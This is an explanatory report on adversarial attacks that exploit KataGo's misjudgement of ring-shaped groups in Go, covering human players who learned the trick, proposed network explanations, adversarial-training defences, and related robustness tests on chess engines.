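White's first moves were poor. By move 9, KataGo's value output gave Black more than a 90% chance of winning, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would also have had a large advantage from there. At move 20, White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board in a shape called a square four. By ordinary judgement the group was dead, because it could not make two eyes. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because an engine that is very strong in an area may not answer every move an opponent plays there.

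At move 74, White started to use the "dead" stones. Black's stones around them were joining up into a ring, and for more than a hundred moves White slowly built a second wall outside it. White had time for this because Black kept playing elsewhere. The ring had no safe connection to Black's other groups and could not make two eyes in time, so once the outer wall was finished, White only had to fill the ring's liberties to capture it.

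Black could have saved the group at any time before White's move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. The game continued for another 109 moves after that move, and White won by 83.5 points.

In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly and is less extreme. In some games KataGo's estimate swings back and forth first. In a game that KataGo played with 4,096 visits, its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

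### People who used the attack

Pelrine was the expert who learned to play the attack unaided. Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go playing AI using a simple trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking, and a player at that level would normally lose to any leading engine.

The player first builds a group for KataGo to surround, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The player then surrounds the ring from outside and makes its capture certain before KataGo defends. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

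On KGS, an online Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest bot on the server at the time. The bot runs its own version of KataGo and had no connection with the researchers. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, Pelrine also captured the ring in the lost game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave the same bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A top professional with nine extra stones would beat almost any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the bot had Pelrine's inner group surrounded from the start, which made the first step slightly harder. Pelrine finished the outer wall by move 141, but it was full of holes, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

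Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. The KataGo network in that game was newer than the one the adversary had trained against, and probably at least as strong. With 4,096 visits, Leela Zero lost six of nine games. Other players later used the method successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

Vice also says that even intermediate players could exploit the blind spot, which probably overstates how easy the attack is for them. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced Go player who had watched both the adversary and human imitators wrote that most people use the attack much less reliably than the adversary does, because they haven't practised enough to keep the engine from accidentally wrecking the plan. But the commenter thought the human version should work better against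 an unfamiliar engine. People who reach a won position usually close off every escape, while the adversary has memorised one network's habits and often blunders at that stage because this network did not punish such mistakes in training.

The attack became harder for people to carry out after KataGo's developers added positions with cyclic groups to its training. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* records Pelrine's attempts in 2024 against a network from December 2023. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before beating it at 512 visits with a version of the attack copied from a newly trained adversary. In that game, Pelrine's last threat looked like an ordinary attempt to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the ring. KataGo correctly evaluated connecting the string as disastrous and gave it up, but then missed its last chance to save the rest. Using a later version with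 a larger ring, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

Pelrine had less success with a different trick from the same project, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Pelrine made it work when KataGo played with a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The trick seems to depend on a delicate balance between the values KataGo gives to moves across the whole board, which a person can't see.

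Commenters in the 2023 discussion disagreed about whether people could have found the original attack by themselves. One guessed that "maybe it gets confused when a group is circular" would be among a group of players' first thousand ideas, and that 100 good players could test a thousand ideas in about ten weeks. Another replied that players had already had strong free engines for about six years without finding it, and that automatic software testing regularly finds faults that human reviewers missed for decades. The second commenter has the better evidence, though nobody had organised the kind of search the first had in mind.

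### Amateurs against the adversary

Tony Wang, the first author of the 2023 paper and a novice at Go, beat the main adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He also won two games against the earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing, by more than 250 points each. The main adversary therefore seems to have learned only a little more ordinary Go than the earlier one.

The adversary was at a slight disadvantage in these games, because its search still predicted its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, and people don't play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have changed much, because their adversaries often failed even against KataGo networks from other stages of training, which are far more like the intended victim than a human novice is.

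### Was Go an easy target?

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it had learned a game in which every opponent tries to find its mistakes. They thought a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too. But they concede that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, which weakens that inference.

Chess is an obvious place to look for similar weaknesses, though the Go project suggests the outcome would be hard to predict. Gleave wrote that before the project began, people who gave an opinion were usually very confident, but about half thought the team was very unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought weaknesses obviously existed and were not worth demonstrating.

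## Why Go networks misjudge cyclic groups

Nearly all the main adversary's wins come from KataGo misjudging closed rings. The patch below, from the middle of a larger board, shows a small version of the trap. X marks Black's stones, O marks White's, and dots mark empty points. Black takes KataGo's role. White's outer stones connect to living groups beyond the patch, and White also holds the points just beyond the gaps at D7 and D1.

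```
   A B C D E F G
7  O O O . O O O
6  O X X X X X O
5  O X O O O X O
4  O X O . O X O
3  O X O O O X O
2  O X X X X X O
1  O O O . O O O
```

Black's ring of sixteen stones has two liberties, D7 and D1, and no eye, because White's stones fill the inside. But the eight white stones inside have only one liberty, D4. Black can capture them by playing there, and the ring would then have ample room for two eyes. If White moves first and plays D7, Black still has time to play D4. If Black plays somewhere else, White takes the ring's last liberty at D1 and captures all sixteen stones.

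A beginner who counted liberties would find D4. Tseng and colleagues note that a person could defend this way against three of the ring attacks they studied, because the groups inside the rings have few liberties. The rings in real games are usually larger and looser, and the deciding move often comes several moves before the capture. But one of their adversaries favoured a diamond of stones that the victim surrounded with a square, a shape almost as small as this one.

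If the stone at B6 is white instead of black, Black's other fifteen stones still form one connected group with the same two liberties. The white stones inside still have D4 as their only liberty and are still cut off, because B6 touches C5 only diagonally. The best moves are also the same. But Black's group is now a chain with two ends instead of a cycle, and tests on KataGo suggest that such changes are enough to remove the error.

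### A counting rule that fails on a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave the most detailed explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the attack from February 2023. KataGo then used a convolutional network, in which each layer recomputes the numbers at a point from those at the point itself and its eight neighbours. Information therefore moves only one point per layer, apart from some board-wide summaries that KataGo adds. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

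To judge whether a large group is safe, such a network has to gather facts from all along it. Wu's guess is that each stone passes a running count of liberties to the next. Number the stones of a group in order, and let ℓ(*i*) be the number of liberties beside stone *i*. After *t* layers, the message that reaches stone *i* from one side is

*m*ₜ(*i*) = ℓ(*i* − 1) + *m*ₜ₋₁(*i* − 1), with *m*₀ = 0.

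The stone's total is its own ℓ(*i*) plus the messages from both sides. On a chain with two ends, nothing arrives from beyond the ends, so the total stops growing once it is right. A ring has no ends, so the messages keep going round and the same liberties are added again.

The group in the diagram has two liberties. The total at B4 is correct after four layers, when a message from each side has brought in one liberty. After twelve layers, each message has passed both gaps and the total is 4. After 28 layers, it is 8. With a white stone at B6, the total at B4 settles at 2.

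A correct rule would have to label each message with where its liberties came from, or record which part of the ring it had already covered. Wu expects such a rule to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. Training games would also seldom require it. Networks handle small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and these rings appear in almost every game. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Wu says a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

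The explainer expresses doubt that this is the whole story, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because the failures appear with a large ring, not with inner liberties alone. Wu had also edited positions from the adversary's games. KataGo misjudged the surrounding group when it linked back to itself, but not when Wu broke the link and kept the inner group shut in. Whether most of the liberties lay outside or inside the ring made no difference.

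These edits are good evidence that the ring shape triggers the error, but weaker evidence that miscounted liberties cause it. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo's network receives some liberty counts as inputs, to address an older fault where engines overlooked that very large groups were about to be captured. Simple double counting should therefore not fool KataGo about a ring with one or two liberties left. The signal that builds up around the ring may be broader, such as evidence of eyes or general safety. Wu allows for this, and is more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason for the error, even if the details are wrong.

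The ring may not have to be complete. In some games that the adversary lost, Wang and colleagues found rings with one stone missing and thought KataGo's network probably still treated them as rings. An empty gap may not stop the messages the way an enemy stone does.

### Activations at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by one stone or two neighbouring stones, so that only one had a complete ring. Within each pair, the liberties, the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most one point. They built one pair by hand and took the others from games against KataGo. The ring was doomed in some pairs and safe in one. As a control, they added a pair in which the ring was broken in both positions and only an irrelevant stone changed.

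They then ran the network on each position without search and compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. A layer of this network has 256 channels, each a map of the whole board with one number per point. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe and absent in the control pair.

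Wang and colleagues also gave the same ring to the network they had attacked and to a later one that KataGo's developers had trained on ring positions. The activations again differed most in these channels. Breaking the ring and retraining the network both changed activations most in the same channels, which suggests that these channels are involved in the error.

The channels at layer 26 may only carry an error that arises earlier. The retrained networks began to diverge gradually from the older ones after about layer 11 and had clearly diverged by layer 21. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels, but they did not alter them to see whether the network's judgement improved. The channels' late position fits Wu's account, since a message needs many layers to travel round a large ring, but many other things that a deep network computes would also appear late.

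### The same error in other engines

The fault does not seem to be an accident of KataGo's training, because other engines share it. Wang and colleagues played their adversary against two other engines without retraining it, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, capturing a ring in the games it won. These rates are far below its 97% against KataGo, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rate among the best 250 in the world, as one of the researchers pointed out in the discussion of the explainer, but the adversary loses to novices.

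Wu set up ring positions in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another engine modeled on AlphaZero, and all three misjudged them badly. Golaxy and FineArt, two strong closed-source Chinese engines, made the same error in test positions that a Go player showed in an online video. Wu suspects that the engines' different playing styles make the trap easier or harder to set, but that the adversary's win rates against them are low mainly because it was not trained to play them.

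In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu recalled testing several engines when the weakness with ring-shaped groups first came to light, in about 2020 or 2021. Wang and colleagues write that they learned of it only after they had trained the adversary. The error was therefore known as a curiosity in analysis for a year or more before anyone exploited it to win games.

### Convolution is not the cause by itself

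Wu's explanation requires convolutional networks, which all these engines probably had. Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go engine with a vision transformer instead. A vision transformer divides the board into patches, here two points by two, and lets every patch draw on every other patch in each layer, so information does not have to pass along a group from neighbour to neighbour.

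The researchers trained this engine from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation, but they estimate that it matched the best humans at 32,768 visits and passed them at 65,536. At the higher setting, it won two of three games against professionals and reached ninth place on the KGS server.

The transformer, playing with 512 visits, lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. The researchers then retrained that adversary against it for 409 GPU-days, and the new version won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary still captured rings, but it kept its inner groups small and filled more of the board. Pelrine beat the transformer with the same method and found it the easiest to beat of all the engines in the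 project. The error also depended on the ring, as it had in KataGo. In one constructed position that Black was winning, the transformer with 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

A control engine with a small convolutional network, trained in the same way, was also highly vulnerable to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so the attack did not exploit a weakness specific to transformers. The control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so the architecture may matter a little. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that mixes convolution with transformer layers, which was more robust on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size but still made errors.

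Before this experiment, Wu had said that a transformer might do better or worse and that nobody Wu knew had tried one. The result shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones that make this mistake. Part of Wu's account could still hold, because a transformer can also learn to trace a group step by step if that works in nearly all its training games. The transformer had only 16 layers and little training compared with KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper one might learn better.

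A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the newer attacks, thought these attacks looked like a problem of depth, with the collapse too far ahead for the network to detect. Wu replied that the attack on the transformer, and another that looked unlike the original, still targeted rings. The one-stone edits also suggest that depth is not the cause, because they reverse the network's judgement without changing the number of moves to the capture. Depth probably helps explain why search fails to correct the error, but not why the network makes it.

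### Self-play and positions that rarely occur

Wu also attributes the error to self-play, which almost never produces positions in which it matters. If a ring does form, the side that could capture it uses the same network, which also rates the ring as safe, so its search is unlikely to explore the capture. The ring then survives, and the network learns from the result that such rings are safe.

Several results fit the explanation that the networks mainly lacked training data on these positions. In Tseng and colleagues' training runs, both the transformer and the convolutional control became vulnerable early, stayed vulnerable, and generally grew more so as they grew stronger. More self-play did not correct the error, but targeted training had an effect. In December 2022, Wu had KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, many of them in contrasting pairs in which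 the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. Two months later, with the share at a few tenths of a percent, Wu reported dramatic changes in the network's predictions for many ring positions, though some kinds were slower to learn. Wang and colleagues found that three KataGo networks of different designs improved against the original adversary at about the same rate for each new batch of training data, as expected if missing data was the main problem.

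Other rare positions cause similar trouble. The transformer's only loss to a professional came after a long and notoriously difficult corner sequence called the Flying Dagger, which early versions of KataGo also misplayed. KataGo's developers fixed this by adding positions from the sequence to its training by hand. Tseng and colleagues did not include those positions, and their engine seemed to have the same weakness. When the professional agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, the engine won.

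It is unclear whether self-play causes this weakness, because nobody seems to have trained a comparably strong engine with a different method and then attacked it. Tseng and colleagues name alternative methods, such as training against a varied population of opponents, and say the fault could instead lie in deep learning more generally.

### Three attempts at a defence

If missing training examples were the only cause of the error, adding them should fix it. Tseng and colleagues tested this on KataGo's own retrained networks and on one that they hardened themselves. Their third defence was a transformer. They trained adversaries against each defended engine with the same method as the original attack.

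KataGo's seeded positions worked well against the adversary that had supplied them. Wang and colleagues' original adversary won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network that used search. They then trained it further against such networks for about 1,155 GPU-days. After that, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and seven of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It now formed the ring in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

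Tseng and colleagues trained another ring-capturing adversary against a network from December 2023, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It built nearly the same inner shape every time. They suspect that the seeded training had made most other shapes ineffective, which narrowed the weakness without removing it. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate had fallen to 3%. With only 293 more GPU-days of training, Tseng and colleagues produced a new adversary that built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

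The researchers designed their own defence as an arms race, starting with the original KataGo network and the original adversary and training each in turn against the other for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the current adversary, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. The final network was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at ordinary Go, but still far stronger than any human.

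The adversary recovered in most rounds by changing the details of the ring. In one round it made the inner group very large, and in others it made the group small or moved the ring towards the centre. A person who knew how to defend against one of these variations would almost certainly know how to defend against them all, but the networks did not generalise in this way. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the hardened network at 65,536 visits.

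Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One surrounded its rings with stones that the victim could have captured at any time. When it threatened to cut a connection in the ring, the victim defended with a move that used up the ring's last spare liberty. The other began by passing several times, relying on a setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once. Both did well against the hardened network at 512 visits but almost always lost at 4,096, so the nine rounds had made the network somewhat harder to beat.

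The table gives the results for all the defended engines. The last column compares the total computation used to produce each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it started from, with the computation used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
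| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, retrained | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, no ring | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large oblong ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New, many capturable stones | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
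| KataGo after nine rounds | New, begins by passing | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original, retrained | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer is high because its own training was short. The adversaries that won only against victims using 512 visits used slightly more themselves, 600. They still won between 13% and 29% of games without any search, so their wins did not come only from searching more deeply than their victims.

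Over the nine rounds, training the victim to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust engine, if someone found a way to generate them with less compute. Nine rounds are too few to test that, and the hardened network might have resisted far better after ninety.

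### An attack without a ring

The "gift" attack in the table is the only clear exception to the pattern. Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to attack rings, hoping it would find something new.

This adversary relies on the rule against recreating an earlier position. KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own, and the adversary captures the pair with a single stone. KataGo now needs to capture that stone, but the rule forbids it because the board would return to its position before the exchange, with KataGo's first stone standing alone. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that this delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, which turns the game in its favor. KataGo's sacrifice would have gained nothing even if the rules had allowed it to recapture, and the network has an input that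 marks moves this rule forbids.

The attack is much less robust than the ring attacks. It quickly becomes less effective once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits, and it won no games against the original KataGo network or the transformer, even when they used only four visits. After Wu added positions from the attack's games to training, it lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably there before the adversary found it. KataGo therefore had at least one other weakness, unrelated to rings, that an opponent could exploit at superhuman settings, and finding it took a targeted search.

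### KataGo's networks since 2024

Tseng and colleagues tested no network newer than May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks of a larger design, which Tseng's team left out because supporting them would have taken extra engineering work. KataGo's training site lists another strong network of that design from March 2026, and the project began moving to transformers that August. There appears to be no published test of any of these newer networks against a newly trained adversary.

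The adversaries of 2023 and 2024 would probably fail against KataGo's transformers, because KataGo has trained on positions from their games and such training has defeated a fixed adversary each time. A new adversary would probably succeed at some level of search, since one did against every defended network. The transformer architecture alone is unlikely to prevent this, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained by self-play had the same weakness. But KataGo's transformers have learned from far more games than that one, and the project has had several more years to collect ring positions, so the weakness could be much narrower by now.

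## What has been tried against chess engines

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trained attack on Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish like the one on KataGo. The closest attempt is a 2020 experiment on much weaker chess engines. Other researchers have checked top engines for errors without trying to beat them, and in the 2000s a few grandmasters won games by steering engines into positions the engines handled badly.

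*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several programs against Stockfish. Some had learned chess by reinforcement learning, and others used evaluation rules evolved by an automated process. At the two higher Stockfish settings, 20,000 and 200,000 positions a move, every program lost every game. Even then Stockfish was playing far below its best, since on the fastest hardware it searches 200,000 positions in less than a thousandth of a second. But the programs were general game players, not designed to exploit weaknesses in Stockfish. An ordinary Go program of modest strength would also lose every game to KataGo, even though KataGo has a blind spot. The losses therefore reflect the programs' ordinary chess strength and are almost no evidence about whether Stockfish has a blind spot.

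One experiment in that work does bear on attacks. The researchers added search to a program trained by reinforcement learning and played it against the same program without search. The score was exactly 50% in every run, apparently because the games got stuck in repetition. Search normally makes a player much stronger, so a learning program can evidently fail to turn an advantage into wins in chess.

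*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) is closer in method but attacks a different kind of target, a network that generates chess games one move at a time, much as a language model generates text. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the network reply with an illegal one. One version chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another uses a probe, a small model that extracts the network's estimate of the board from its internal activations, and chooses the move that makes this estimate most wrong. The researchers also tried a method from Vafa and colleagues, which plays the legal move the network rates least likely, leading it into unfamiliar positions.

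The Go adversary also used legal moves to steer its victim and read the victim's outputs. But a chess engine can't play an illegal move, because ordinary program code lists the legal moves and the network only chooses among them or evaluates the resulting positions.

### One method in both games

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained opponents against chess and Go engines, but only the 2020 version of their paper reports both. The version published in 2022 covers AlphaZero-type engines only in Go.

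The 2020 experiments used in-house AlphaZero-type engines, one for each game. An attacker that combined a network with tree search was then trained against each frozen engine. The attacker's search drew the engine's replies from the engine's policy output, as Wang and colleagues' later sampling method did, although the engine also searched in the actual games.

The chess engine trained for 400,000 minibatches according to the main text and 550,000 according to the appendix. A minibatch is the set of positions used for one update of the network. The attacker beat the version trained for 50,000 minibatches but failed against those trained for 100,000 or more, although even these were far weaker than the top chess engines.

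This result does not meet the standard of repeated wins at superhuman settings, because the only engine that lost was a weak one from early in its training. The failures against later versions are harder to interpret, but they do not show that those engines were robust. Stockfish would have beaten any of these engines easily, so the attacker missed many ways to win. This suggests a weakness in the attack, at least in chess, where an attacker that mostly draws has few wins to learn from.

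In Go, by contrast, the attacker won at every search setting the researchers gave the victim. In one win, described in the appendix to the 2020 version, the attacker refused to pass until the board was almost full. Both players then passed and the attacker won the count, although the victim's value output had predicted a certain win for the victim. Timbers and colleagues guess that the victim had met such boards only at the start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that they were losing positions.

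More search did not stop the victim from making a losing pass. Its policy output gave passing a very low probability, so passing entered the search tree only at the very end of the game, and the value output then rated passing as a sure win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a certain win, but the engine passed anyway because passing already had too many visits.

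The trick closely resembles Wang and colleagues' pass attack, which helps settle a dispute in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*. The post treated two teams' discovery of distinct exploits in distinct programs as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable. A commenter asked how anyone knew the exploits were distinct, since the DeepMind paper did not describe its own. The 2022 version does not describe it, but the 2020 appendix shows an exploit that does not involve rings. It is therefore distinct from the ring attack, but much less distinct from the pass attack.

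The two versions of the paper differ as follows.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Victim in chess | AlphaZero-type engine at several stages of training | A player that moves at random |
| Result in chess | Won against the engine after 50,000 minibatches, failed from 100,000 | 90% of the highest possible score |
| Victim in Go | AlphaZero-type engine at several search settings | Two AlphaZero-type engines with 800 visits a move |
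| Result in Go | Won at every search setting | About 20% and 40% of games, and about 90% after training in stages |
| Exploit in Go | Victim passes on a nearly full board | Not described |

The Go figures look inconsistent because they come from different experiments. In 2020 the researchers varied the victim's search. In 2022 they fixed it at 800 visits and compared two engines whose value outputs they had trained differently. The 2022 figures better indicate how exploitable such engines are, because they come with exact settings. The attackers behind the 20% and 40% had trained for only 100,000 steps, an eighth of the 800,000 in the standard procedure. The higher figure came from an attacker that played the victim at 1, 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 visits. The gradual increase probably helped, and the seven stages may also have given it more training in total.

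Nobody seems to have reported a chess attack trained in stages against successively stronger versions of an engine, as Wang and colleagues did to beat KataGo. Training in stages might have worked in chess, where the 2020 attacker succeeded against an early version of the engine but failed against later ones. An attacker that can beat the engine at 50,000 minibatches is a natural starting point for attacking it at 60,000.

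Timbers and colleagues did not say why they left the chess engines out of the 2022 paper. The only chess result left in it is a basic check that the method works. Against a player that moved at random, their attacker got 90% of the possible score in chess and 100% in Go. A random mover soon loses its pieces, so the missing points in chess probably come from games in which the attacker was far ahead but failed to checkmate. A chess experiment described on the same page as the 2020 results supports this explanation. Apart from a few games in the first batch, the attacker never lost, but its draws lasted 440 single moves on average, compared with 116 for its wins.

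This is still the only comparison in which the same people used the same method on both games, and it supports the view that chess networks are harder to exploit. That support is limited because the engines were not matched for strength, and because the only Go exploit the researchers described depends on passing and counting points, which have no equivalent in chess. An attacker that had to find something like the ring weakness might have failed in Go as well. Wang and colleagues also found a pass attack first, and the ring attack appeared only after they had blocked it.

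### Checking an engine against itself

Other researchers have looked for errors in superhuman chess engines. Nobody plays well enough to say whether Leela's evaluation of a difficult position is right, but it is possible to say when two of its evaluations cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used four rules of this kind:

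- If the two sides exchange positions and colours, the evaluation should stay the same for the player to move.
- If the board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it should change nothing.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the expected result.
- If the player makes the move that the engine recommends, the evaluation should hardly change.

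The researchers gave Leela 400 visits a move, which is enough for superhuman play. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 random positions with four pieces a side and no pawns. Leela's evaluations range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw.

Leela's evaluations were nearly always consistent. They changed by more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a win, in about 0.09% of the pawnless positions and 0.03% of the positions where its recommended move was played. Forced moves produced such a change in about 0.01% of positions, and colour swaps in fewer still. But 0.03% of 400,000 positions is about 120, and some of the errors were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate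 fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

The number of errors depended heavily on search. The table shows how often playing the recommended move changed Leela's evaluation by more than a given amount.

| Leela's visits | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
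| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

Without search, Leela's network gave badly inconsistent evaluations in about one position in thirty. A hundred visits removed most of these errors, and further search reduced the rest more slowly. Increasing the search from 400 to 3,200 visits cut the number of errors by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of error counted. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes a similar pattern in AlphaZero-type systems for board games, in which search hides specific failures of the policy and value networks.

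Fluri and colleagues also searched for errors deliberately. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions, kept those on which Leela's evaluation changed most when they rotated the board 180 degrees, and combined and altered these over up to 20 generations. They repeated this until they had examined 50,000 positions. With Leela at 1,600 visits, the search found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling, and one run found a position on which the two evaluations differed by more than 1, the difference between a draw and a win.

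This is the closest anyone has come to an adversarial search against a current type of chess engine, and it used only 50,000 positions a run. But it optimised positions rather than moves, and its alterations included moving a piece to any empty square and replacing a piece on both sides at once, which no player can do. Positions with four pieces a side and no pawns also seldom occur in games. Like the added stones with which Lan and colleagues confused KataGo, these positions do not meet the requirements of legal play and repeated wins. The rook move from the master game comes closer to meeting them, because the position arose in a real game and Leela would have lost from it. A player would still have to reach that position against Leela, and at higher visit counts Leela might not choose the move.

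Stockfish 15.1 failed the same checks. The researchers had it search about 81,000 positions a move, enough to score level with Leela at 400 visits. Playing the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 1.1% of positions, and rotating or reflecting the board did so in 1.8%. These rates are much higher than Leela's, but they aren't directly comparable. Leela gives a score of 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's scores reach 1 as soon as a win is likely enough, which exaggerates the differences.

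Stockfish could at that time still run with its old handwritten evaluation, which needed about 4.1 million positions a move to play at the same level. Its evaluations were then inconsistent less often than with the neural network. When Fluri and colleagues cut its search to the 81,000 positions that the neural version used, inconsistencies became about as frequent as in the neural version or more so, and on the pawnless boards 6.9% of evaluations differed by more than 0.5. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation. If so, Stockfish at full speed should be far more consistent than these figures suggest.

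### Why mirrored boards get different scores

In 2023, a team of software engineers reported many inconsistencies in Stockfish 15 after running a similar test. They used metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether that effect occurs. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the test and then varied its conditions in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025).

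They reproduced the original finding. When Stockfish searched to a depth of ten single moves, about one position in ten had a mirror image whose evaluation differed by more than a pawn's worth. But depth 10 is very shallow for Stockfish. Four titled players the team interviewed all considered it too low for any purpose, and some normally used a depth of 25 or 30. The original set of positions was also unusual because it included random positions, endgames and checkmate problems.

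Deeper search did not remove the inconsistencies on the original positions, as Martin and colleagues had expected it to. At depths of 15 and 20, the scores of mirrored boards differed slightly more often than before. But deeper search greatly reduced the inconsistencies on positions from real games. The team took 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, by players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, hardly any had a reflected version whose score differed by more than 0.3 of a pawn. They also ran 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each without a depth limit, and in every case the difference disappeared beyond some depth.

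Stockfish 15's scores for a position and its mirror image can differ erratically. In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, at depth 20, it gave White an advantage of 0.66 of a pawn, which is slight. On the mirrored board, it gave the same side 2.17, which is normally enough to win. At depths 19 and 21, the two scores were close enough to pass the test, and from about depth 25 they settled down.

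Martin and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Stockfish generates legal moves in an order that depends on the squares, so mirroring the board changes the order. Alpha-beta search uses the results of earlier moves to decide how much to search later ones, so a different order can produce a different score at the same depth. To test this, they altered the code to generate corresponding moves in the same order for a position and its mirror image. In most cases where the scores had differed, the difference then fell to exactly zero. They concluded that the behaviour is a normal feature of the search and not a fault.

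This makes most of Stockfish's inconsistencies useless to an opponent. An opponent cannot steer towards an error that appears at depth 20 and disappears at depth 21, and Stockfish searches well beyond both depths in tournament games. The same may not be true of Leela's errors, because Martin and colleagues tested only Stockfish, and Leela does not search one depth at a time.

An engine could pass such tests and still have a blind spot, because consistency checks miss errors that the engine makes in every version of a position. Most of them would miss the ring weakness in KataGo. A ring of stones is still a ring after a rotation, a reflection or an exchange of colours, and there is no reason to expect the network to judge it correctly in one version and wrongly in another. Comparing the evaluation before and after the recommended move would not help much either. KataGo's estimate usually collapses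 only when the ring is nearly lost, so a tester would have to look at the last few moves of a game that an adversary had already won. A sample of 400,000 positions from master games would contain hardly any rings of the dangerous kind.

### Locked positions and human opponents

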